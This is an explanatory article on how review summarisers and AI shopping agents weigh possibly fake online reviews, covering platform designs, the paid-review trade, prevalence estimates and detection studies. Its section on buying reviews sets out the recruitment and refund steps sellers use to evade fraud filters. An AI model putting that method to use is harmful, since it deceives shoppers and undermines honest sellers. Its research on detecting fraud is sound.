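# How language models weigh online reviews that may be fabricated

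## Reviews as testimony, and how a language model reads them

An online customer review is a short public report, usually with a rating of one to five stars, in which someone describes a product they say they have used. An air purifier may have a few hundred reviews, but many shoppers will not read any of them, because the shop's page now has a machine-written summary above them. Amazon began testing these summaries in June 2023, and Digital Trends' *Amazon expands use of generative AI to summarize product reviews* reproduces one about an air purifier. It has an opening line of general approval, three sentences of detail, and a closing line that marks it as AI-generated. According to the three sentences, many customers praised the way the purifier cleared the air, it was quiet and got rid of smells, and some customers had "mixed opinions on its effectiveness in reducing allergies and asthma."

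A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, wrote that paragraph. A summariser is a system that uses such a model to condense many reviews into a short text. Summarisers are useful mainly because products can have more reviews than a shopper will read. The Amazon products sampled in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) had between 323 and 15,594 reviews each, with a mean of 2,075. But a shopper who reads a three-sentence summary instead loses most of what a careful reader would use to judge the reviews, such as the dates, the wording, the reviewers' names and any cluster of five-star reviews in one week. Without these details, it is hard to tell whether "many customers" means forty households or one seller with forty accounts.

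### What the reader takes on trust

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for a report that someone asks others to believe on their word. A shopper who reads that a purifier is quiet has not heard it run, and cannot before buying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) calls this the "Vulnerability problem": the hearer does not check the report, and depends on the reliability and sincerity of other people, often strangers. Plato and Locke both thought testimony an inferior source of belief for that reason. Philosophers still disagree about whether testimony has any authority of its own. According to the encyclopedia, reductionists deny that it does, so they hold that trust in it has to rest on perception, memory and inference, while anti-reductionists reject that view.

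A reader who trusts reviews relies on three things. The first is honesty, that each writer reports what they believe. The second is competence, that the writer can judge what they report. Anyone who has run the purifier overnight can tell whether it hums, but a buyer whose asthma eased in the month that pollen season ended can't easily tell whether the filter helped. The third is that each writer reports their own experience, which is easy to overlook because it concerns the reviews as a group. If nine of ten reviewers copied the tenth, the reader has one person's report rather than ten, even if the tenth was sincere.

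### Fake, incentivised and mistaken reviews

A fake review misstates who wrote it, whether the writer used the product, or why they wrote it. The writer might be a manufacturer's employee posing as a shopper, or a stranger who never opened the box. A fake review can still describe the product accurately, because the definition depends only on what is misstated about the writer. For example, a paid reviewer may praise a purifier for being quiet when it really is quiet. But the reviewer would have praised a noisy one in the same words, so the review is no evidence of how noisy the purifier is.

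An incentivised review is written in return for money, a refund or a free product, whether or not the experience was real. Someone who received a free purifier, ran it for a month and mentions the gift has written an incentivised review that is not fake. The review would also be fake if they left out the gift and presented themselves as an ordinary customer, because they would be misstating why they wrote it.

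Platforms set their own rules, which cover a wider range of reviews. Amazon defines fake reviews as intentionally misleading ones whose information is "not impartial, authentic, or intended for that product or service." It also bans some reviews whose writers may well be sincere, such as a review by someone who seems to be a close friend of the product's author, a review of a game in exchange for in-game credits, or a musician's praise for a peer who praises them in return. Apple's *About Ratings and Reviews* also prohibits compensated or incentivised reviews on its App Store.

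Other reviews mislead unintentionally. Until early 2026, Amazon pooled reviews across all variations of a product, even when they differed significantly in features. An accurate complaint about a small purifier could appear under a large one, and no fraud filter would have caught it, because a real buyer wrote it. According to Amazon's *Changes to review sharing across product variations starting from Feb 12*, the company now shares reviews only between variations with minor differences.

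A similar ambiguity affects groups of reviews. A campaign is a set of reviews or pages that look separate but that one party ordered or wrote. It is the usual means of volume manipulation, which raises the number of apparently separate reports without adding separate experiences. Spontaneous agreement can look the same. If a purifier is quiet, fifty unconnected buyers will say so in much the same few words, and they may do it within a fortnight if the seller has just cut the price. In *Customers can't review product*, a merchant, Seller_GzBcsIwrjM9Wr, describes what may be such a case. Amazon had noticed "unusual reviewing activity" on the merchant's product and restricted it to reviews from verified purchases, but the merchant swears that the customers were genuine, unprompted and unpaid. A reader of the forum cannot tell who is right, though Amazon may be able to, because it holds records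 that the reader does not.

### Inside a platform's own summariser

Apple has published the fullest account of a review summariser in use. The system has written short summaries of app reviews since iOS 18.4 and, according to Apple, works in five steps.

1. It filters out reviews that contain spam, profanity or fraud.
2. A language model breaks each remaining review into "insights", single statements that each cover one topic with one sentiment. Suppose someone writes of a food delivery app that ordering is fast, the checkout crashes and the noodles came cold. That review yields three insights.
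3. A second model gives every insight a topic name. The system merges names that mean the same thing, so that "crashes at checkout" and "payment screen freezes" can count towards one topic. It also separates experience of the app from experience outside it, and gives the latter low priority, which disposes of the noodles.
4. The system selects topics, with popularity first and then balance, relevance, helpfulness and freshness. From those topics it picks representative insights, and it makes sure that they are consistent with the app's overall star rating.
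5. A third model turns the chosen insights into a paragraph of 100 to 300 characters. Apple trained it on summaries by human experts, and then on pairs that set the model's own draft beside a human editor's corrected version.

Apple refreshes the summaries at least once a week, and only for apps with enough reviews, according to *Ratings, reviews, and responses*, its guidance for developers.

In this design, nearly all the judgement about trust happens in the first step. Insights from a review that passes the filter count like any others, and Apple describes no later step that gives doubtful reviews less weight or checks whether two insights came from connected accounts. The third step merges topic names but not authors. Merging the names makes the count of opinions more accurate, but the count still includes any invented ones that passed the filter. Comparing the summary with the star rating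 is a sensible guard against dwelling on a rare complaint, but bought five-star reviews move the rating and the text together, so the two will still agree.

Apple's quality checks do not test whether reviews are genuine. Human raters scored thousands of sample summaries on safety, groundedness, composition and helpfulness, with a unanimous vote needed for safety and a majority for the rest. A summary is grounded if it faithfully represents its source reviews, so a faithful summary of forty invented reviews would pass.

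Amazon uses purchase records as the main filter for its review highlights. Announcing the feature in India, Amazon (2023) stated that the highlights use only reviews from verified purchases, meaning those labelled by the platform as coming from an account that bought the item there. Amazon tells sellers that people who bought the item elsewhere may also post reviews, and its *Customer Product Review Policies* defends this by noting that someone who received the product as a gift can still have a useful opinion. The highlights leave those people out. Amazon's announcement says this restriction ensures that the highlights reflect "the genuine experiences of actual customers", but a purchase record can't establish that, because it shows only that an account paid, and a seller can refund the money afterwards.

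eComEngine (2023), a firm that sells review-monitoring software to Amazon merchants, reports two other Amazon rules. Several customers must voice the same opinion before a highlight appears, and there must be a minimum number of reviews. An Amazon moderator contradicted the second rule in *Appearance of Feature Ratings on a Listing with 8 Reviews*, telling Seller_pvItnYoyxDOsZ that the feature has no minimum or maximum. The first rule therefore rests on a second-hand account that was wrong, or at least out of date, about the minimum. It is still plausible, because the feature exists to show what customers mention frequently. A shopper in India who taps "ease of use" sees how many mentions were positive and how many negative, along with representative reviews. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at the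 furniture retailer Wayfair, which picks the aspects that reviewers mention most often for each product and then samples reviews to match.

A rule that several people must agree protects a product against one crank or liar. It does little against someone who can post several reviews, especially on a listing with only eight, where a few fake ones are enough. The number of reviews matters to honest sellers too. eComEngine advises a seller with an inaccurate highlight to get more reviews so that the correct information surfaces.

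Some merchants complain of the reverse, that a few reviews count for too much. In *AI reviews are misleading and damaging our brand*, Seller_fvJ1D7zFUvfBV reports that the summary for a product with a 4.6-star average presented one old, harsh review as a major issue, and that sales then suffered. The seller is an interested party describing its own sales. A moderator replied that sellers cannot switch the feature off, but that Amazon's staff audit its output and replace highlights they find inaccurate. The moderator treats a highlight as inaccurate if it does not reflect the reviews, which is much the same standard as Apple's groundedness.

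A platform has much more evidence it could use than the purchase record. Amazon's fraud systems examine an account's links to other accounts, its sign-ins and its review history. They also consider customers' reports of abuse and, according to Amazon, whether the seller has invested in advertising, which could innocently explain a burst of new reviews. All of this helps show whether fifty reviews came from fifty people. In the published descriptions, Amazon uses this evidence to decide which reviews to accept, and the model that writes the summary paragraph then works from the text. The spoken product summaries that Amazon has tested go beyond reviews the company can check, drawing on information from across the web as well as customer reviews.

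### What an outside assistant gets

A shopping agent is a language model system that compares products and recommends or buys one for a user. When a company other than the shop runs it, the agent has none of those records. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, is a well-documented case because Amazon took Perplexity to court over it. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the browser's assistant works, as the judges understood it. When the user asks for an item, the assistant sends screenshots of the page on the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The assistant therefore has the same information as a person at that screen, which includes the review text, the stars and the verified label, but not whether two reviewers signed in from the same device.

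Amazon emphasizes this difference. Its data science manager Josh Meek says that someone outside the company cannot always tell a fake review from an authentic one. He says a product may gather reviews quickly because the seller advertised or set a good price, and a customer may mistake bad grammar for a sign of fakery. Amazon adds that critics get detection wrong because they lack its data and have to make large assumptions. Amazon has a stake in this argument, since it also deflects outside audits of its store. Meek's examples are still fair, and they apply as much to a language model reading the page as to a human critic.

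Often the outside assistant does not get the whole page either. TechSpot's *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews* (2026) reports that Amazon shows only eight reviews per product, with no sorting or filtering tools, to accounts it suspects of automated scraping. The restriction came to light because it also affected human shoppers, including a long-standing customer who was researching a dehumidifier and uses no AI browsing tools. Amazon restored the customer's access several days after an appeal. The company called such cases isolated and would not disclose what triggers the restriction. On a product with 2,075 reviews, a restricted agent would see about one review in 260 and could not filter for one-star complaints.

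Some agents cannot read a site at all because it blocks them. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon is working to keep out agents from Google and OpenAI, and that its advertising business, worth $68 billion a year, may be part of the reason. Other sites also block agents, sometimes because they mistake them for scrapers (Parvez, 2026, *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*).

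On August 4, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out the order that had kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts. It held that, under the hacking statutes, the user is the one who accesses the shop and the agent is a tool. The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the decision concerns software that runs on the shopper's own machine, and Muse runs in Meta's cloud. The decision also does not require a shop to show every visitor every review. An agent that cannot reach the reviews has to answer from whatever else it retrieves, which may include pages that a seller planted for it to find.

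### Two questions for a summariser

However the reviews arrive, the summariser has to judge how far to trust each report and how many separate reports there are. Suppose 60 of the purifier's reviews call it quiet and 15 call it loud. A tally of mentions gives four to one, and "customers find it quiet" is a fair summary of the text. But if the seller commissioned 45 of the 60 favourable reviews, the buyers are evenly split, 15 to 15, and the other 45 reviews amount to a single statement from the seller, who has an interest in the sale.

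Whether reviews come from separate, honest buyers is a different question from whether their claims deserve belief. Suppose fifty real, unconnected buyers honestly say an air filter eased their asthma, when the relief actually came from the end of the pollen season. Their reports deserve little weight as evidence about asthma. If a truthful buyer posts about the same quiet night from three accounts, the claim about noise deserves belief, but the three posts should count as one report.

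## How fake reviews are bought, and how common they are

A seller who wants 45 favourable reviews of a purifier can get them from real shoppers by giving each one a free purifier. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied this trade. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the study's research assistants visited private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers look for reviewers, picked posts more or less at random, and traced each advertised item to its Amazon page. They found about 1,500 products whose sellers had asked for fake reviews in writing. Most earlier researchers had used reviews caught by a site's filter or fakes written in a laboratory.

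The groups were easy to find by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review." On an average day in 2020, there were about 23 groups, each with some 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. Multiplying these numbers to get totals would double-count, because the same sellers and reviewers appear in several groups. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

### One purchase, step by step

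A typical deal went like this:

1. The seller posts a photo of the product in the group with a phrase such as "need reviews" or "refund after pp", where "pp" means PayPal.
2. A group member answers by private message. Sellers want people in the United States who have an Amazon account and have reviewed things before.
3. The seller sends search words instead of a link, to avoid Amazon's fraud detection, and the member finds the product in Amazon's search results.
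4. The member buys it at the listed price and waits. Sellers usually ask for ten days.
5. The member posts a five-star review, which should be long and detailed and include photos or a video.
6. The seller refunds the price through PayPal, usually with the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of products the seller added a commission, which averaged $6.24 and never went above $15.

Because of the fourth step, these reviews carry the verified purchase label, and the refund goes through another company. Among the reviews that Amazon later deleted from these products, 98% had the label, compared with 96% of the reviews that stayed up. Restricting a summary to verified purchases, as Amazon does in its review highlights, would still include nearly all of the bought reviews.

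These reviews are fake rather than merely incentivised, because the writer hides the payment and gets it only for a five-star rating. According to He and colleagues, many of the writers never used the product or even opened the box.

Sellers often leave the recruiting to agents. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) describes how agents advertise products to paid reviewers, known in the trade as "jennies". Three quarters of the jennies in the study first found the work through targeted Facebook adverts. They belonged to six review groups on average, and one belonged to 25. The same people therefore review for many unrelated sellers, which is useful for detecting them.

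The trade in fake reviews has continued despite several rounds of enforcement. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes much the same arrangement in October 2026, in which sellers still use Facebook to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Specialised websites run a similar business with hired people or bots. Osborne also reports cases of Canadian professional practices paying for Google reviews, and points out that honest sellers are tempted to buy reviews too when they see rivals get away with it. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against the company.

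A Google review doesn't require a purchase, so a broker can skip most of the six steps. The British consumer group Which? found dozens of sites selling Google reviews just by searching for them. One of these sites, Xealme, added 19 reviews to the page of a business called Gold Lion Labs within a week. Four of the reviewers had also reviewed the same tennis racket shop in Surrey.

### What a bought review costs and earns

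He and colleagues work out how many extra sales a fake review must bring in to pay for itself. The seller gives away one unit and also loses the sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission on the order. Each ordinary sale that follows earns the profit margin less Amazon's commission. If every quantity is a share of the price, the break-even number of extra sales is

Q = (1 − λ + τ + f + c) / (λ − c)

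where λ is the gross margin (the share of the price left after making the product), τ the sales tax, f PayPal's fee and c Amazon's commission. The price itself cancels out. He and colleagues put tax at 6.56%, PayPal's fee at 2.9% and the commission at 8% for some categories and 15% for most others.

For example, two products might each sell for $25 in a category with an 8% commission, with one costing $15 to make and the other $20. A fake review of the first costs its seller $19.37, which is $15 for the unit plus $4.37 in tax, fee and commission. Each ordinary sale earns $8, so 2.4 extra sales cover the review. A fake review of the second costs $24.37 and each sale earns only $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews therefore make more sense for the product that costs less to make, and He and colleagues think many inexpensive imports have margins so wide that about one extra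 sale is enough. This calculation leaves out the risk of punishment.

The paid reviews seem to increase sales. After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and weekly sales rose from about 16 units to about 20. Some of those sales were the paid reviewers' own orders. Many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so these figures alone don't isolate the reviews' effect on sales.

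A purge by Amazon allowed a better test. In mid-March 2020 the company deleted far more reviews than usual, and 74 of the products started recruiting at about that time. Their sellers tried to buy reviews but got little or no increase. He and colleagues compared them with 1,307 products that had recruited at other times, matching the two groups on characteristics such as age and rating. They estimated a 45.5% gap in sales rank in favour of the products that got their reviews. Sales in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the gap disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later. The main weakness is that pandemic lockdowns began in the same month, and the method corrects for them only to the extent that they affected all the products alike.

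Some economists have argued that fake reviews could work like advertising, with good sellers buying the most because their customers come back and recommend them, but what happened to these products' ratings counts against that theory. When sellers began recruiting reviewers, the products averaged 4.4 stars, slightly more than their competitors, and only 8% had no reviews. After recruiting stopped, their ratings fell below where they had started, and the share of one-star reviews rose considerably. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of ratings were one-star two months after it ended. Some of those buyers may have been trying to bring down an inflated average, but even they had evidently expected something better.

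Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited reviewers. It seems to have targeted the right ones, since the deleted reviews had higher ratings and more photos than the rest. But the median deleted review had been up for 53 days, and the average was more than 100, while the median recruiting period lasted only six days. A summary written before the deletions would have included the bought reviews. The products also kept their better positions in Amazon's search results for at least two months after recruiting ended.

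Sellers have good reason to insist on realistic writing. Alma Economics' *Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023) describes an experiment for the British government in which about 4,800 people chose between three similar products in a mock online shop. Some of them saw a version in which the researchers had written five of one product's 25 reviews. Well-written fakes made people 3.1% more likely to choose that product, while clumsy ones made them 5.3% less likely.

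### Negative fakes and review bombing

In the Facebook groups, sellers bought only positive reviews. Attacking a rival on Amazon is expensive because the attacker has to buy the rival's product. At the tax and fee rates above, a one-star review of a competitor's $25 purifier would cost $27.37, and the competitor would keep the proceeds of the sale. Customers put off by the review might also buy from a third seller instead of the attacker.

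Attacking a competitor with fake reviews costs less on sites that do not require a purchase. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016), a study of Yelp reviews, found that restaurants sometimes posted fraudulent negative reviews of their competitors, according to Boston University, where Zervas taught.

Review bombing is a burst of hostile reviews from many people at once, usually over something other than how the product works. Suppose the head of the purifier company insults a football club, and 2,000 fans post one-star reviews that weekend. Fans who pretend to own a purifier are writing fake reviews, but owners who say openly that they are angry about the remark are not, even though their reviews don't describe how well the purifier cleans the air. This can happen without anyone organising or paying for it, so a search for brokers and hired accounts could find nothing.

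Fake negative reviews do not always hurt their target. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, examined 58 million reviews of the 40,570 apps that reached the top 1,500 in China's App Store between November 2018 and October 2019. Helped by a language model, they separated manipulated reviews from those Apple had filtered out for other reasons. Doubling an app's fake five-star reviews was associated with a rise of 11.1%, or 82 places, in its sales ranking within a week. Doubling its fake one-star reviews was also associated with a rise, of 9.2% or 68 places.

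The paper's explanation is that extra reviews of any kind make an app more visible, and that readers see through the negative ones. In its text analysis, fake praise closely resembled real praise, while fake complaints were worded differently from real ones. The effects were weaker for paid apps, non-game apps and apps from established developers, which fits the idea that people read more carefully when they have more at stake. The lift turned negative after about a month, as Apple removed the reviews, and the whole distortion could take six months to clear.

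These are associations, and news coverage of an app could attract both new users and attackers in the same week. The explanation also depends on human readers ignoring the fake complaints. A summariser that tallies complaints would count the fake ones too, unless something removes them first.

### Why the percentages differ

Researchers can rarely check which reviews in a random sample are fake, because often only the writer and the buyer know. Each published percentage is therefore based on a proxy for fake reviews. Luca and Zervas used the reviews that Yelp's filter had hidden, and Gu and colleagues similarly started from Apple's filter. Alma Economics trained a model on the products from the Facebook groups and ran it on reviews from nine shopping sites. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, used the same products to train a classifier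 to detect sellers who buy reviews, then applied it to Amazon's home and kitchen category. The Transparency Company's *$300 Billion in Estimated Annual Consumer Harm Linked to Fake Reviews* reports the result of running the firm's own software on reviews of local services.

| Study | Sample | What counted as fake | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and Zervas | Yelp reviews of 3,625 Boston-area restaurants, 2004–2012 | Hidden by Yelp's filter | 16% of reviews | Either direction |
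| Gu and colleagues | 58 million App Store reviews in China, 2018–2019 | Filtered by Apple, then judged manipulated | About 9% of reviews | Probably too low |
| Alma Economics | 2.1 million reviews on nine shopping sites | Judged fake by a trained model | 11–15% of reviews | Probably too high |
| He and colleagues, network study | About 65,000 home and kitchen products on Amazon | Seller judged to buy reviews | At most about 5% of products | Either direction |
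| The Transparency Company | 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services | "Highly suspicious or likely fake" | Nearly 14% of reviews | Unknown |

The Yelp figure is now mainly of historical interest. Yelp's filter hides some honest reviews and misses skilful fakes, and nobody outside the company can tell which error is larger. Luca and Zervas acknowledged this, but argued that filtered reviews were a good enough proxy for fraud to study which restaurants cheat, a less demanding use than counting fakes. The rate also depends on the sample, as Alabama Public Radio (2013) reported that Yelp had filtered about 25% of reviews for businesses of all kinds, compared with 16% for Boston restaurants. The App Store figure also leaves out every fake that Apple failed to catch, but Gu and colleagues removed the filtered reviews that were not manipulated.

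Alma Economics defines a fake review as one that doesn't reflect a genuine experience and is designed to mislead. Its model measures something looser, because the Facebook data show which products had bought reviews but not which reviews were bought. If a model learns to flag every review of such a product, it will count honest reviews as fake and overestimate the total.

The model's test results also look too good. It classified more than 99.9% of held-back reviews correctly, while He and colleagues' classifier, built with many of the same features from the same source, got 86% of held-back products right. This is probably because Alma split its data by review, although most of the features describe products. Reviews of one purifier could then appear in both the training and test sets, and a model could classify them correctly by memorising the purifier's figures, without learning much about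 fakes.

The range of 11% to 15% reflects different sets of reviews and is not a margin of error. The low end comes from Amazon, where the model flagged 11.1% of reviews in home and kitchen, 11.5% in sports and outdoors and 12.9% in electronics. The high end is the average for all nine sites, weighted by number of reviews. The eight other sites had rates between 32.5% and 46.1%. They supplied about 11% of the reviews, which raised the pooled rate from about 12% for Amazon alone to about 15%. Weighting every site equally would have given an average of about 35%. Alma advises much more caution with the eight smaller sites, where few people had reviewed more than one product and the model had little information to use. The Amazon reviews stop in October 2018.

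Observing sellers directly avoids guesswork about who is cheating, but the 1,500 products came from groups that exist to sell fake reviews, so they can't show how common such products are overall. The network study estimates this with a classifier, which adds its own errors. The classifier will miss sellers who recruit reviewers through other channels, and it will flag some honest sellers. Where few sellers buy reviews, even a low false-positive rate can mean that many of the flagged sellers are honest.

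The main problem with The Transparency Company's figure is that outsiders can't check it, because the algorithms are proprietary. The Tynan Files' *Did that product really earn its five-star rating?* reports that they use more than 170 signals, from writing style to exclamation marks, and that the study covered only fake positive reviews on Google Maps. Curtis Boyd, the company's founder, told the newsletter that the firm had applied its strictest standard and that the true share was probably double. But the company was planning to sell businesses a badge certifying that their reviews are genuine, so it stood to gain if people believed that fakes are common.

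The company also reported that AI had written 2.3 million of the 73 million reviews, wholly or in part. This is a separate measure from how many were fake, because genuine customers also use AI. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* points out that some use it to express what they really think, and some who are not native English speakers use it to get the language right. Murphy and Cox (2025) report an estimate by the detection firm Originality.ai that 34.4% of reviews of American law offices posted in 2025 were probably AI-written. That estimate may also include genuine reviews written with a chatbot's help, and it would miss fake reviews written by hand.

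### Where "30%" and "42%" come from

One widely circulated figure comes from Fakespot, a service that checked online reviews for signs of fraud. NBC New York, citing Senator Richard Blumenthal, reported that Fakespot had found 42% of 720 million Amazon reviews in 2020 to be "phony". Fakespot itself called them "unreliable", which is a weaker claim. The sample may also overrepresent listings that already looked suspicious, if it consisted of listings that Fakespot's users had chosen to check.

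The 30% figure has passed through more sources. Alma Economics mentions a "commonly-cited estimate from Fakespot of 31%" and links to a trade news story whose URL rounds it to 30. It gives no sample or method for the number, but used it to decide how many fakes to put in its mock shop, averaging the 31% with its own 11–15% and adjusting the result to 20%. Marketing pages have since attributed the figure to other sources. SetForgetGrow's *What Percentage of Online Reviews Are Fake?* (2025) presents 30% as an aggregate across all platforms, and in the same sentence puts the major review sites between 4.9% and 10.7%. Both can be true only if the remaining sites have rates well above 30%.

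Some results are close to those figures, such as Alma's for eight smaller sites, which Alma warns against relying on, and Boyd's guess that the real figure is twice 14%. No published measurement that others could check supports either the 30% or the 42%, though the true share on some sites could be that high.

Better-founded numbers also tend to grow as people repeat them. Yelp had filtered 16% of reviews, which Boston University's magazine reported as "at least 16 percent" being fake. A Which? policy paper gave the British government's estimate of 11–15% as "roughly one in seven", which is close to the top of the range (the bottom is about one in nine).

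### Why an average says little about one product

Even a correct average would be a poor guide to a particular purifier, because fakes are not spread evenly. In the network study, two groups of closely linked products made up only 3.4% of the home and kitchen category but contained about 70% of the products that the classifier flagged as buying reviews. Even if it had flagged every product in both groups, the flagged products would make up only about 5% of the category and about 1.5% of the products outside the groups. In one of the groups, it flagged 83% of products. An average of 5% would therefore be far too low for a product in that group and too high for nearly every other product.

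Almost none of the sellers in the Facebook groups were well-known brands, although He and colleagues note that such brands may buy reviews through more private channels. Nearly all the products came from third-party sellers rather than from Amazon itself. The most common type of product, humidifiers, made up only about 1% of the sample.

Suppose ten purifiers have 100 reviews each and 12% of the thousand reviews are fake. There could be twelve fakes on every product's page, or sixty on each of two pages and none on the other eight. In the second case, a summariser that gave every favourable review 12% less weight would penalise eight honest sellers and still leave the two dishonest ones with most of the benefit of the fake reviews they bought.

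The share of fake reviews on a single page also changes over time. A seller may recruit reviewers for six days and nearly double the rate of new reviews, but many of the bought reviews may be deleted two months later. Summaries of the same purifier's reviews in March and June could therefore reflect very different mixtures of real and paid opinion.

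## How fake reviews are detected

Detectors look for patterns in the text, ratings and dates of reviews, and in the accounts that posted them. If a seller recruits forty reviewers in a week, for example, detectors can compare the forty reviews and also look at the other products that most of those accounts have reviewed. Some detectors classify single reviews, while others classify whole products or accounts, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

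### Wording

Text is the easiest signal to get, since a detector needs only the review itself. A text classifier learns from labelled examples which words are more common in fake reviews than in genuine ones. Ott, Choi and colleagues built an influential early classifier in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011). They paid 400 online workers a dollar each to imagine they worked in a hotel's marketing department and write a realistic, favourable review as if they had been guests. For genuine reviews, they used 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels. Their best classifier labelled 89.8% of the reviews correctly when tested on hotels it had not been trained on. Three students who judged 160 of the reviews labelled 53%, 57% and 62% correctly.

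Ott and colleagues found that genuine hotel reviews contained more words like "bathroom", "floor" and "small", while fake ones contained more like "husband", "vacation", "luxury" and, most of all, "Chicago". They suggest that people who have never been in a room have trouble inventing its layout, so they write about the trip instead. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) asked language models to explain the link with "Chicago". The models gave the plausible answer that invented reviews tend to include a hotel's full name, city included. Fake reviews of Houston hotels may show the same habit, but the word "Chicago" would not help detect them.

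Qu and colleagues also had four language models judge an enlarged set of 1,600 Chicago reviews, half of them fake, without any labelled examples. Haiku 4.5 got 67% right, GPT-5 mini 65%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64% and Nova Pro 55%. All four missed more than half of the fakes, and Nova Pro missed 81%. Giving them a list of the patterns behind the telltale words added only two to five percentage points. A simple word-counting classifier trained on the same kind of reviews did far better, with an F1 score of 0.88. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fakes a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right.

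A seller can defeat a text classifier by learning which words it flags and telling writers to avoid them. It is even simpler to send writers the product so they can describe details such as its buttons. The economist Brett Hollenbeck, who studies the fake review trade, says in Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?* that many text-based methods work poorly because paid reviewers have a strong financial incentive to get past Amazon's filter.

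### Where the labels come from

The researchers could be certain that Ott's fake reviews were fake because they had commissioned them. But the fake and genuine reviews also came from different people writing for different websites, and the fake reviewers had not visited the hotels. A classifier could score well by picking up any of those differences.

Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, measured how much this matters. They recruited 1,169 people to review smartphones. Some owners wrote what they thought of their phone and others wrote the opposite, while people who didn't own a particular phone made up a review of it. The researchers also collected verified-purchase reviews from Amazon, matched as far as possible by phone and star rating, and treated them as honest.

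When all the reviews came from recruited owners, so that only honesty differed, the classifier got about 60% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones right. When the honest reviews came from Amazon instead, accuracy rose to between 84% and 87%. With honest reviews from Amazon and fakes from people who did not own the phone, the set-up closest to Ott's, it reached about 88%. The classifier could also tell Amazon reviews from honest recruited reviews almost as well as from dishonest ones. Most of its apparent ability to detect lies was therefore an ability to recognise where a text came from. Some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake, but that would not explain why accuracy was so much lower when the source was the same.

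Researchers who don't commission fake reviews usually use a website's own filtering decisions as labels. Yelp is convenient for this because, as Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues note in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, it has kept filtered reviews visible while most sites have not. Its algorithm is a trade secret, though, and a classifier trained on its decisions also learns its mistakes. *Fake Review Detection Using Behavioral and Contextual Features* (2020) also points to lower detection accuracy on real Yelp data than on fake reviews written for research.

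Researchers still rely on both kinds of label. In *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection*, Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista (2026) trained a detector on Ott's hotel reviews and Yelp's filter decisions, and gave it a library of 768,683 more reviews that Yelp had sorted. After further training, the detector achieved an F1 score of 0.90 on reviews of other kinds of product. But the fakes in that test came from GPT-2 and ULMFiT, language models from before 2020 whose writing is much easier to recognise than that of current models.

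### The "Hidden Persuaders" studies

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested people and models on better-written fakes. They analysed the length, punctuation, slang and spelling mistakes of several thousand Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then instructed OpenAI's o1 model to write reviews with the same habits, including about one mistake for every two reviews. The test set had 25 of these and 25 real Amazon reviews.

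In the first study, 288 British adults read all 50 reviews in random order, along with product information, and marked each one as real or fake. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They recognised 66% of the real reviews but only 36% of the fakes. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, and people who were more confident were no more accurate. Younger people did slightly better, but familiarity with language models did not help.

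The second study gave the same reviews to seven language models that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in March 2025. Each model judged every review three times. None scored above 50%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 38%. Most labelled nearly everything real, and Grok-3 did so every time. On average, the models caught 9% of the fakes. Even o1, which had written the fakes, caught about 1% of them and reported confidence of 86 out of 100.

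The third study looked at which reviews people and models got wrong. People were suspicious of praise, so they tended to catch fake reviews with high star ratings but also to reject real ones. Fake complaints fooled them most. The models were more affected by length. They tended to accept long reviews, which made them more accurate on real reviews but less accurate on fakes. They also made more mistakes on strongly positive reviews, both real and fake. Sellers ask paid reviewers for long, detailed, five-star reviews, so the models' errors help these sellers more than people's errors do. These patterns come from only 25 reviews of each kind and six models, with Grok-3 left out because its answers never varied.

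Later results are better for human readers. By July 2026, a public quiz described in Lancaster University's *Text editions* (2026) had 7,066 scored responses, with an average of 64.8% correct on hotel reviews. The players chose to take part, and many found the quiz through a newspaper article about AI and language. Some of the AI reviews were also written from prompts that simply asked for a positive review, which probably made them easier to spot than Meng's.

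Trained detectors can do much better still on text that resembles their training data. *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.9998 for a detector of machine-written Google reviews tested on such text, but performance fell on a benchmark of Reddit posts, news and film reviews. A seller can also produce unfamiliar text by switching to a model the detector wasn't trained on or by rewriting reviews by hand.

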